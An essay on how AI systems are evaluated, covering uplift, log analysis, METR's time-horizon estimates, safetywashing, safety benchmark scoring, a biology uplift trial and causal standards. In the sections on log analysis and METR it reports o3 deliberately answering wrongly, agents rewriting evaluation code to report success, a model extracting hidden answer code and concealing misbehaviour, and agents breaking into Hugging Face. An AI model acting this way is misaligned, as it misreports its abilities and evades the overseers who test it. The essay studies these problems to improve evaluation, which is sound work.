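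Uplift is how much access to an AI system changes what people achieve. Some of the four claims can be true when others are false. A system may be able to break into a network but never do so unasked, and a system that can't complete a break-in alone may still help a person get past the hardest step.

### Why one success counts for more than many failures

If a system breaks into a test network once in 100 attempts, its score is 1%, but it has shown that it can break in. An attacker can try again, and with a 1% chance per attempt, would succeed at least once in 300 independent attempts about 95% of the time. For dangerous capabilities, it therefore makes sense to set Harding and Sharadin's threshold for reliable success very low.

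If the system fails all 100 times, the evaluator knows much less. Part of the problem is chance. If the true success rate is $p$, the probability of 100 failures in a row is:

$$(1-p)^{100}$$

The chance of 100 failures in a row is still about 5% when $p$ is 0.03, so 100 failures can't confidently rule out a success rate of 3%. More failed attempts would lower that limit, but they wouldn't correct for a handicap that affected every attempt.

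Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected examples of such handicaps from published evaluations:

- Errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks in some tests, and adding missing tools often improved performance by over 10%.
- A scoring bug in one set of software tasks led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.
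- Some evaluators counted a refusal as a failure, although a model that refuses a task may be able to do it.
- Cybersecurity agents kept improving as testers let them produce more text, so failure on a small budget did not show that they would fail on a large one.
- OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because it would be penalised for doing too well. Researchers call such deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

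An evaluator who claims inability therefore has to report which tools, prompts, budgets and numbers of attempts they tried.

A claim of ability also requires that the success be genuine. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that found the answers to cybersecurity challenges in online blogs, and others that changed the evaluation code so that it reported success. These agents showed some ability, but not the one the benchmark was built to test.

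### What pass rates left out

Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to look for such problems in an agent's log, which records what the agent received, did and produced during a test. They demonstrate this with results for 13 models on 50 tasks from τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and must follow the company's policy. The usual score, pass^5, is the share of tasks that an agent would complete five times out of five.

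The researchers first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those that better agents failed more often than weaker agents did. Language models then read the logs and judged whether each answer should have counted as correct, and the researchers checked every flagged task by hand. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

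Part of that rise is automatic, because removing tasks that agents nearly always fail raises the average. The two figures imply that agents passed only about 1.6% of the flawed tasks. The 40.0% figure is the better estimate only if those tasks really were faulty, which seems likely, since another team had already found many of the same errors.

The corrected score can still make an agent look more ready for customers than it is. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. An airline with persistent customers would want to know this before choosing between them.

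Very different failures also count the same in a pass rate. A coding agent that makes a small syntax error gets the same zero as one that deletes a branch of a company's code. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A score alone would not have shown how they obtained it.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks can't replace log analysis, because nobody can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. They also reject the objection that only outcomes matter in the real world, because a benchmark is supposed to predict behaviour elsewhere, and a win that depends on a flaw in the test may not happen again if the conditions change slightly.

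A harder objection is that language models have to read most of the logs, and they make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that finding a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task. This is reasonable when the aim is to find incidents, since people can check the few that a model flags and confirm that an agent did something dangerous. It's less reassuring when a model flags nothing, because the model may have missed an incident.

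### Eleven hours or 270

How an evaluator treats cheating can also determine the score. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and an attempt counts as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness.

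| What METR does with cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The choice of rule can therefore change the model's rank as well as its score.

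None of the three rules cleanly measures how well the model does software work. Counting an attempt that involved cheating as a failure may make the estimate too low, because the model might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting it as a success credits the model with hours of software work when it may only have found the answer. Discarding it assumes that the tasks on which the model cheated are like the others, and here it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

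The cheating is also evidence about the model's propensities, which the time horizon doesn't measure under any scoring rule. But METR believes that the prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a count of cheating attempts wouldn't measure propensity alone.

If a score shows less cheating, the model may be behaving better or hiding its behaviour better, and an evaluator can't tell which from the score alone. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved and concealed it. METR found it somewhat reassuring that this behaviour was so overt and that OpenAI had caught it, since OpenAI would then probably catch more dangerous tendencies too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

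### How a general score enters a release decision

METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerously capable. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, and thought it fell short of the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework. METR based these conclusions on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This combined evidence suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones.

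METR had used a time horizon more directly in an earlier judgement. It had found that models developed in small steps from GPT-5-Thinking were unlikely to pose risks by automating AI research or by copying themselves out of human control. When it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Because this was on trend and METR saw no risky changes in the model's design, its training incentives or what it could act on, it judged the model to be a low-risk, incremental improvement.

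There is a good case for using a general score in a safety evaluation. No single test can cover a threat as broad as automated research, but evaluators can use a time horizon or a capability index to check whether a new model is only slightly more capable than one they have already examined. A rough figure is enough if the danger would require far more capability than the model has. For example, even the upper end of the range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was under six hours, while research projects commonly take weeks or months.

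The argument works only if the danger depends on the kind of capability the score reflects and the margin is larger than the possible error. A model with an ordinary overall score could still be unusually good at one dangerous task. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper limits ran from 40 to 11,400 hours, so the time horizon no longer provided a clear margin. The trend is a weaker substitute because it can't rule out that a particular model is an exception.

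A reader also has to consider who supplied the evidence and who could suppress it. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR understood this review to be about confidential information and says the review didn't change its conclusions. But METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Safety scores that mostly reflect capability

A low capability score may reassure evaluators about what a system can do, but they need other tests for how it tends to behave. Many benchmarks are presented as direct tests of safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how far scores on these benchmarks merely reflected general capability.

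They applied principal component analysis to the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. They used each model's value on the first component, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance, as its capability score. They then reversed any safety scale on which a higher number meant less safety, and calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the results on each safety benchmark.

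| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives replies that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike when making decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to get around its refusals | −0.31 |
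| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help someone make weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the average correlation between the capability benchmarks was 0.675. Around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with general capability, so a developer could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain as progress in safety.

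Their results for BBQ, the test of social bias, fit what Desai and colleagues later found. Scores on the questions whose text contains the answer correlated with capability at 0.77, compared with −0.37 for the ambiguous questions. The benchmark's creators had included the questions that contain the answer only for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as a measure of safety.

A high correlation with capability doesn't mean that a property is unimportant. A model that repeats fewer medical misconceptions is safer in that respect, even if it does so only because it knows more. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is any good, since random numbers would also have a low correlation with capability.

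Much of the pattern makes sense once we separate the four safety claims. ETHICS tests the ability to recognise moral considerations, while the sycophancy test concerns a propensity. WMDP tests a dangerous ability with the scale reversed, so we should expect a strong negative correlation. Ren and colleagues also distinguish knowledge from propensity, but warn against predicting a correlation from such distinctions without measuring it.

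### What later studies found

Later studies of agents have found no consistent relationship between capability and safe behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety scores and their ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a high rating but was among the models most prone to unsafe actions. Claude 4 Sonnet also had a very high rating but was much less prone to them than most models rated above it.

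In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and measured capability with two exams, MMLU and GPQA. Models that scored higher on the exams tended to do better at customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. But they tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, where the correlation was −0.44 for 21 models. That correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the group to 40 models, though the change could be due to chance. These results are consistent with the 2024 study, which also found low or negative correlations for jailbreaks and sycophancy.

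Their main question was whether one safety benchmark could replace another when a developer compares models. They found that three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently:

- R-Judge asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe.
- InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads.
- AgentHarm tests how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

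Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models, 0.89 out of 1. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the lowest share of any model. It was also one of the weakest models on GPQA. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so some of the model's high score may come from failing at tasks rather than refusing them. If so, a more capable model with the same propensities would complete more of the harmful tasks.

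The official R-Judge score has a different flaw, and a program that gives the same answer every time can exploit it. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.690. Five of the 21 models that gave usable answers scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

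Small studies of this kind can easily mislead. Across seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm scores and recognising harmless records, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value.

AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test agreed most strongly, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjustment for the exam results. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. The agreement supports a claim about harmful compliance, but Wang and colleagues don't take it as evidence of safety in general.

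### Ninety-nine harmless results and one catastrophe

Averaging the results of even a good propensity test can be misleading. Suppose two agents each handle 100 requests for a company. Agent A makes ten mistakes that cost $100 each, while agent B makes one mistake that destroys records worth $1 million.

| Agent | Requests handled without harm | Average loss per request |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | $10 |
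| B | 99% | $10,000 |

B has the better safety rate, but its average loss is a thousand times as high. The rate counts every failure equally and, like any average, lets good results offset bad ones, even though the 99 harmless requests don't restore the lost records.

Averaging the losses ranks the two agents correctly, provided that someone can assign a numerical value to the harm. If a failure could kill people, an evaluator may prefer a rule that no other result can offset, such as blocking release after a single verified failure of that kind. Such a rule requires a very thorough search for failures, because Agent B could easily have completed a test of 50 requests without a mistake.

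Most safety benchmarks don't record the information either method would need. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

Yu and colleagues also want evaluators to consider how often each kind of request occurs in practice:

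$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those about hate or toxicity. In a collection of real conversations, about 0.05% of requests were about self-harm and 0.14% were about hate or toxicity. For every million requests, the formula gives about 11 unrefused requests about self-harm and 69 about hate or toxicity, a sixfold difference even though the refusal rates are similar. These estimates don't measure how harmful each reply would be, and they assume that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the test prompts.

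An overall score can also hide a category of failures. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives models safety scores from 0 to 1 for their responses to harmful requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.89 overall and Mistral Large scored 0.17. Many models scored below 0.10 on automated decision-making and on advice in heavily regulated industries, although nearly all scored above 0.75 on non-consensual nudity. *DeepSight* (2026) compares 14 models on several frontier risks. No model ranked first on more than two of these risks, and models with top overall scores could still show critical risks in particular areas.

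GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00 on AIR-BENCH Live, but a filter in front of each model had blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The scores are good evidence about the filtered services the testers used, but they provide no evidence about what the models would do if a prompt got past the filter.

*EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), recommends separately reporting a model's capability, the robustness of its behaviour, and what its developer discloses about governance, rather than combining them into a single safety score.

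### Why uplift needs a trial with people

Uplift is a comparison between two situations:

$$\text{uplift} = \text{success rate with access} - \text{success rate without access}$$

A benchmark that tests a model alone doesn't measure how well people do a task with the model or without it. A model may answer 90% of expert questions correctly and still be little help to a novice who doesn't know what to ask or can't spot the wrong answers. It may also add little because a search engine would have helped as much.

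In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides who gets access to AI, so the two groups are alike on average in everything else. If their results then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference can be attributed to the access. Comparing people who already use AI with people who don't wouldn't justify that conclusion, because the users might be more skilled or more motivated to begin with. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a trial's comparison breaks down if members of the control group secretly use AI, and that updates to the models during a trial can make it unclear what the researchers are testing.

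*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

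The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. The people with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but none of these differences was significant.

This result doesn't show that AI gave no uplift. The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, but its 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the completion rate or cut it by about three quarters. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

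They then pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that people with AI succeeded on a typical task at 1.42 times the rate of people without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The people with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the pooled estimate is weaker evidence than a planned comparison would have been.

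The researchers had chosen the models for their strong results on biology benchmarks, so the small effect needs explaining. The models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials, and novices may not have noticed. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows techniques that are hard to describe in text. Four in ten people with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

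The effect can be much larger on tasks done entirely at a computer. In Zhang (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with expert results. But the models often did better alone than with a novice, so even on these tasks, the models' scores alone would have been a poor estimate of what people achieved with them.

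Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and had GPT-5 only for the last few weeks. Later models may make fewer errors, people may have become better at using them, and developers may connect them to tools that automate laboratory work. The researchers therefore warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate of the risk. Under the trial guidelines, a single study counts as evidence about one configuration of people, tasks and models. Higher benchmark scores since 2025 are a good reason to run the trial again, but nobody can use them to calculate how many novices would now succeed.

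## Does each kind of evaluation need its own causal or explanatory standard?

Researchers run a randomised trial to find out what access to AI causes, but they can rank systems on a benchmark without mentioning causes at all. They disagree about whether both kinds of evaluation should meet the same standard. There are four main views:

- The standard should depend on what someone claims from a result.
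- Causal inference, a set of methods for working out what would have happened under a different choice, can serve as a common framework for all evaluation.
- A single theory of abilities and demands can both explain and predict results.
- People can compare systems and predict their results without any account of causes.

### Three claims about a refused bet

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) makes the clearest argument for holding different claims to different standards. The paper concerns language models that predict people's decisions, such as whether someone will accept a gamble, and give a reason for each decision. Researchers often treat success at these tasks as evidence that the model explains the decision. Wang separates three claims and sets a standard of evidence for each.

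| Claim | What supports it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts people's choices | Accurate predictions of choices it hasn't seen | Why people made those choices |
| The model gives plausible reasons | Readers or experts who find the reasons convincing and informative | Whether those reasons had anything to do with the choices |
| The model explains the choices | Evidence that links its account to a particular cause and rules out weaker rivals | Other tasks and other groups of people |

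Evidence for the first two claims, even when combined, isn't evidence for the third. Suppose one program predicts people's choices from statistical patterns, and another writes a plausible reason for each prediction. Together they can produce accurate predictions and convincing reasons, even though neither has identified how people decide.

For example, suppose someone turns down a coin toss that pays $110 for heads and costs $100 for tails. A model predicts the refusal and attributes it to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. But the person might dislike uncertainty instead. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could add $100 to every outcome, so the choice is between a certain $100 and a toss for $210 or nothing. Someone who only minds losses, and counts them from zero, should now choose the toss, which is worth $105 on average. Someone who dislikes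 uncertainty should still take the certain $100. A program that attaches familiar psychological terms to predicted choices could mention loss aversion in both cases.

Wang requires researchers who claim to explain something to name what they are explaining, rule out the weaker rivals that their design leaves open, choose a test that suits the target, and limit the claim to what they tested. Eye movements might be good evidence about what a person paid attention to, but they would be irrelevant to a study of policy decisions in old records. Wang therefore proposes no single score or threshold for explanation.

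The argument is about models of human decisions, but it also applies to AI evaluation, because a system can pass a test of prediction but fail one of explanation. Kane similarly views validity as a property of a particular use of a score.

Researchers also need to say whether they are explaining the model or the thing it models. *Dimensions of Explanatory Value in NLP Models* (van Deemter, 2023) gives the example of a program that grades student essays very badly but highlights the passages that led to each grade. The highlights may explain the program's decisions, but they can't explain what makes an essay good, because the program's grades are a poor measure of quality.

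### The case for one causal framework

Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, point out that many of the questions developers ask have the same form. They want to know how an outcome $Y$ would differ if they made choice $a$ instead of choice $a'$. The average difference is:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a) - Y(a')]$$

$Y(a)$ is the outcome under choice $a$, which could be a prompt, a set of training data or a model. Nobody can observe the outcomes of two different choices for the same case under the same conditions, so the developer has to estimate the one that didn't happen.

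The main example is a router, a program that sends each user's request to one of several models. Suppose a company's router sends most hard requests to a large model and most easy ones to a small model. The company's log records how often each model succeeded.

| | Hard requests | Easy requests | All requests it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 70% of 800 | 95% of 200 | 75% |
| Small model | 50% of 200 | 90% of 800 | 82% |

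The small model appears to be seven points better, although the large model did better on both kinds of request. If each model had handled all 2,000 requests, half of them hard, the large one would have succeeded on 82.5% and the small one on 70%.

This correction works only if the log records everything that affected both the choice of model and the chance of success. If the router also responded to signs of difficulty that the labels "hard" and "easy" don't capture, the corrected figures would still be wrong. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and other logged information are enough. The company could avoid the problem by assigning some requests to models at random.

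When the relevant information is a long text rather than a simple label, Frauen and colleagues recommend a method called double machine learning. One program predicts from the text which model the router chose, and another predicts the outcome. The analyst then checks whether the two programs' errors are related. This can help with complicated data, but it can't adjust for anything missing from the log.

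Evaluators who use a causal framework also have to ask whether their data could answer the question at all, which is what statisticians call identifiability. Suppose the only grader is a language model that favours long answers. Collecting more of its grades will make the biased estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the grades users would give. Two different goals could also lead a model to behave identically in training but differently under new conditions. Its behaviour in training then can't show which goal it has, so an honest evaluator would report a range of possibilities.

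Leeb and colleagues extend the argument to reasoning. They want evaluators to check that a system gets the right answer for the right reasons, which is a causal claim about how it processes the question. In their example, a man collecting protection money at 4:30 asks whether he can reach $10,000 before 7:00. He collects an average of $800 per shop and needs ten minutes to move between shops. The chatbot calculates that he needs 200 minutes and says yes. "Yes" is correct, because 13 shops require only 12 moves, which take two hours. But 200 minutes after 4:30 is 7:50, so the chatbot's answer contradicts its own calculation. An evaluator who checked only the answer would mark it as correct.

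The shared language is useful because the same mistake can occur in many settings. The same kind of bias arises when a router sends hard requests to one model and when leaderboard users give hard questions to one model, and evaluators can correct it the same way in both cases.

However, some of the methods that Frauen and colleagues discuss don't require evaluators to identify a cause. Suppose a language model accepts 82% of 10,000 replies. In a random sample of 500 of those replies, the model accepts 81% and human graders accept 74%. The evaluator can subtract the seven-point difference from 82% and estimate that people would accept about 75% of all the replies. This works because the sample is random, and the evaluator doesn't need to know why the model is more lenient. Leeb and colleagues themselves say they aren't claiming that causality is all evaluators need.

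### Can one theory explain and predict?

Zhou and colleagues think their demand ratings can support both explanation and prediction. They object that programs trained on the text of test items rely on features that people can't easily interpret. Expert-designed models of ability are easier to understand, but experts have to build each one and label the items. The demand ratings are meant to avoid both problems.

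The same ratings can show what a benchmark tests. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks require abilities besides the one they are supposed to measure, or lack items at some levels of that ability. Developers could use the forecasts to route requests or to reject those a system would probably get wrong. Zhou and colleagues expect that others can add scales for propensities that affect safety or fairness.

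This is a good argument for sharing scales between the two purposes, but it doesn't show that the two claims need the same evidence. One of the 18 scales rates how unusual an item is, partly because a system may have memorised common items. If systems do better on common items, a forecaster can use that pattern without knowing whether memorisation is responsible. Someone who wants to explain the success has to test whether memorisation caused it, for instance by training a model without those items.

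Van Deemter connects performance to explanation without relying on interventions. He treats a model of human language use as a scientific hypothesis, and uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how plausible it is:

$$P(M \mid D,X) = \frac{P(D \mid M,X)\,P(M \mid X)}{P(D \mid X)}$$

$M$ is the model, $D$ is the new data and $X$ is everything researchers already knew. The first term in the numerator measures performance, or how well the model accounts for the data. The second is the model's plausibility beforehand, which depends on its simplicity and its fit with existing knowledge. If one model makes the data twice as probable as another but was a quarter as plausible beforehand, it is half as plausible afterwards.

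Performance and simplicity can favour different models. Van Deemter compares two models of how people describe an object so that a listener can pick it out. One produced more human-like descriptions in an experiment, but its instructions take about a page, while the other takes only two equations. A performance score alone would leave out part of what he means by explanatory value. On Woodward's account, a simple and plausible model that performs well would still have to show what happens when someone changes the supposed cause.

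### The case for predicting without causes

According to what Wang calls the prediction-first view, accurate prediction is a central scientific achievement in itself, and a model whose workings nobody understands can be more useful than a theory that is easy to understand but less accurate. Wang accepts this and objects only to calling such predictions explanations.

Much of the evidence on benchmarks fits the view that a score can support predictions without a causal explanation. Methods that did best on ImageNet usually did best on other collections of photographs, so researchers could choose between methods without knowing why some did better. A law firm can also estimate how often a system makes mistakes by checking its answers to a random sample of the firm's own requests. If the firm had to identify the cause of every mistake first, it might never get a useful estimate.

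Some interpretability researchers, including Nanda and colleagues, take a similar position. In 2025 they proposed judging interpretability methods by success on practical test tasks, chosen because success on them would help with a larger goal. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, reply that this works only if the tasks rule out internal explanations that would pass them but fail at the larger goal. They cite detectors, built on sparse autoencoders, that stopped working when the data changed.

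This is a good objection to relying on one narrow test. But someone who only wants to predict could test detectors on several new kinds of data without asking which internal process makes them work. The causal approach has a clearer advantage when nobody can test the new conditions in advance, because knowing the cause may help researchers predict what will happen.

### Five practices compared

The table gives one typical question for each of five evaluation practices.

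| Practice | Question | Quantity estimated | Comparison needed | Causal assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Which system will answer more questions like these correctly? | Difference in expected accuracy | Both systems on the same items in the same harness | Neither did better because it had trained on the items |
| Adversarial testing | Can an attacker get harmful instructions from the system? | Whether at least one attack succeeds | None, but someone has to verify the success | A fault in the test did not produce the success |
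| Randomised trial | How much does access to AI change what people achieve? | Average difference in success | Randomly chosen groups with and without access | Access is the only systematic difference between the groups |
| Interpretability study | Does activity in this part of the model affect refusals? | Change in the refusal rate | The same prompts with and without an altered activity | The alteration doesn't damage the model in some other way |
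| Field monitoring | How often does the system fail in actual use? | Failure rate | None, but the checked cases must be representative | A failure doesn't make a case more or less likely to reach the checker |

Every row involves a causal assumption, but only the trial and the interpretability study investigate an effect. The answer in any row would change if the evaluator asked a different question.

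Suppose an adversarial tester disguises 50 harmful requests as fiction, and the system complies with ten. One verified success is enough to show that the system is vulnerable. To show that the disguise got past the system's refusals, the tester also needs to send the same 50 requests without it. If the system complies with ten of those as well, there is no sign that the disguise helped. A single standard for all adversarial tests would therefore not work, because the claim about the disguise needs this comparison and the claim about vulnerability doesn't.

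Joshi and colleagues show how widely claims can differ in interpretability alone. They use a ladder of three kinds of question, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed, and apply it to a model's refusals:

- **Association:** Can researchers predict refusals from the model's internal activity? If so, information about refusal is available there, but the model may not use it.
- **Intervention:** Do refusals change when researchers alter that activity? If so, the alteration affects refusals under the tested conditions, but it might not do so on new attacks.
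- **Counterfactual:** On a particular prompt where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? Researchers need further assumptions to answer this, including what else would have stayed the same.

If reviewers required every interpretability study to include an intervention on the model, they would reject a useful alarm that only has to detect when a refusal is likely. They might also accept a researcher's claim to have found *the* mechanism behind refusals, even though intervening on one part of a model can't rule out that other parts do the same job. Joshi and colleagues accept that the requirements depend on the use. For example, sorting prompts into two classes requires less precise knowledge of a model's internal features than editing one piece of its knowledge.

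A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. The researchers judged a claim's strength largely by verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely, so the figure measures possible exaggeration rather than false findings. A rule about methods wouldn't solve this problem, because the problem is claiming more than the method supports.

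The same applies to field monitoring. The company in the router example can use its log to count failures, but it needs much stronger assumptions to decide which model to use. A randomized trial with novices can show that access to AI helped them on average, but not why it helped or whether it would help experts.

### Causal assumptions and causal conclusions

Some of this disagreement goes away once we separate the causal assumptions needed to trust a result from the causal conclusions people draw from it. Suppose the company keeps its router and wants to predict how often the small model will succeed next month. The 82% from the log is a good forecast if the requests, the router and the model stay the same. The company doesn't need to know that the small model looks good because it gets easier requests.

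Now suppose the company plans to send every request to the small model. The 82% forecast is then wrong, and the company should use the corrected figure of 70%. The log hasn't changed, but the company is now asking about the effect of its own decision, so it has to account for why the router sent each request where it did.

The first forecast still depends on the causal assumption that nothing affecting the success rate will change. But the company can assume this without listing those factors, and its conclusion doesn't attribute the success to any of them. Benchmarking often works the same way. An evaluator has to assume that training on the test items didn't raise a model's score, but may conclude only that the model would do about as well on similar items.

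Frauen and colleagues are therefore right that causal assumptions matter in much of AI evaluation, even when nobody mentions them. The prediction-first view is also right that not every evaluation needs a full causal diagram or has to identify a mechanism, but its defenders still have to say which conditions must stay the same for a score to keep predicting. This matters most when people act on the score, as when developers train on the legal benchmark's questions and its scores stop predicting the quality of memos.

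A causal conclusion doesn't always require a known mechanism. If a large trial showed that access to AI doubled novices' success, we could conclude that access caused the improvement without knowing whether the models' instructions or their encouragement made the difference. A standard that required a mechanism would wrongly reject that conclusion.

### Deriving the test from the claim

If standards should depend on claims, evaluators need a way to derive a standard from a claim. *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) proposes four steps: state the claimed capability, identify the theory behind it, work out what that theory requires of the system and its surroundings, and check whether the proposed test can distinguish the capability from simpler substitutes. A test is inadequate if a system without the required mechanism can pass it, or if the test can't single out a system that has the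 mechanism.

Kalaitzidis applies this to a 2026 proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for AI that learns on its own from experience. They suggest comparing how many attempts a system and a person need to learn a new task, and measuring how many hours of language the system needs to reach a child's level. Kalaitzidis objects that their claim draws on cybernetics, the study of systems that correct themselves through feedback from their surroundings. A system could learn a new task quickly without such self-correction, because its training covered similar tasks.

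Suppose two systems each learn a new game in 20 attempts. The evaluator then scrambles the feedback they receive. If one still needs 20 attempts and the other no longer learns, only the second seems to depend on feedback. The number of attempts in the original test didn't reveal this difference. Kalaitzidis warns that when researchers keep using such a measure, they may start to treat success on it as the definition of learning and stop noticing what it leaves out.

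The procedure is useful because it forces people to say what would count against a claim before they build the test. But it applies only to claims about mechanisms. A developer who says only that a system learns new games in 20 attempts has already provided the right evidence.

The standard also depends on which theory the evaluator chooses. Under some of the theories Kalaitzidis uses, competence cannot be separated from the setting in which people acquire it. Under those theories, no system could meet the standard for general autonomous learning, and Kalaitzidis accepts that the claim itself may be incoherent. An evaluator could therefore defeat almost any claim by picking a demanding enough theory. Kalaitzidis regards disagreement over what a theory requires as informative, but developers and evaluators would still need to agree on which theory the claim relies on.

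One of Kalaitzidis's grounds for rejecting the framework is that ordinary benchmarks predict relevant behaviour in new conditions at least as well as tests derived from it. So even a standard designed to identify mechanisms has to be judged partly by how well it predicts. Researchers still have to find out whether the tests proposed so far work.

### Would many standards make results incomparable?

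One objection to tying standards to claims is that evaluators could pick whichever standard a system is most likely to meet. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) distinguishes types of explanation with different criteria, such as explanations that reveal a model's inner mechanisms and explanations that make its output understandable. A developer who fails to find the mechanism could offer an understandable account instead and still call the model "explained".

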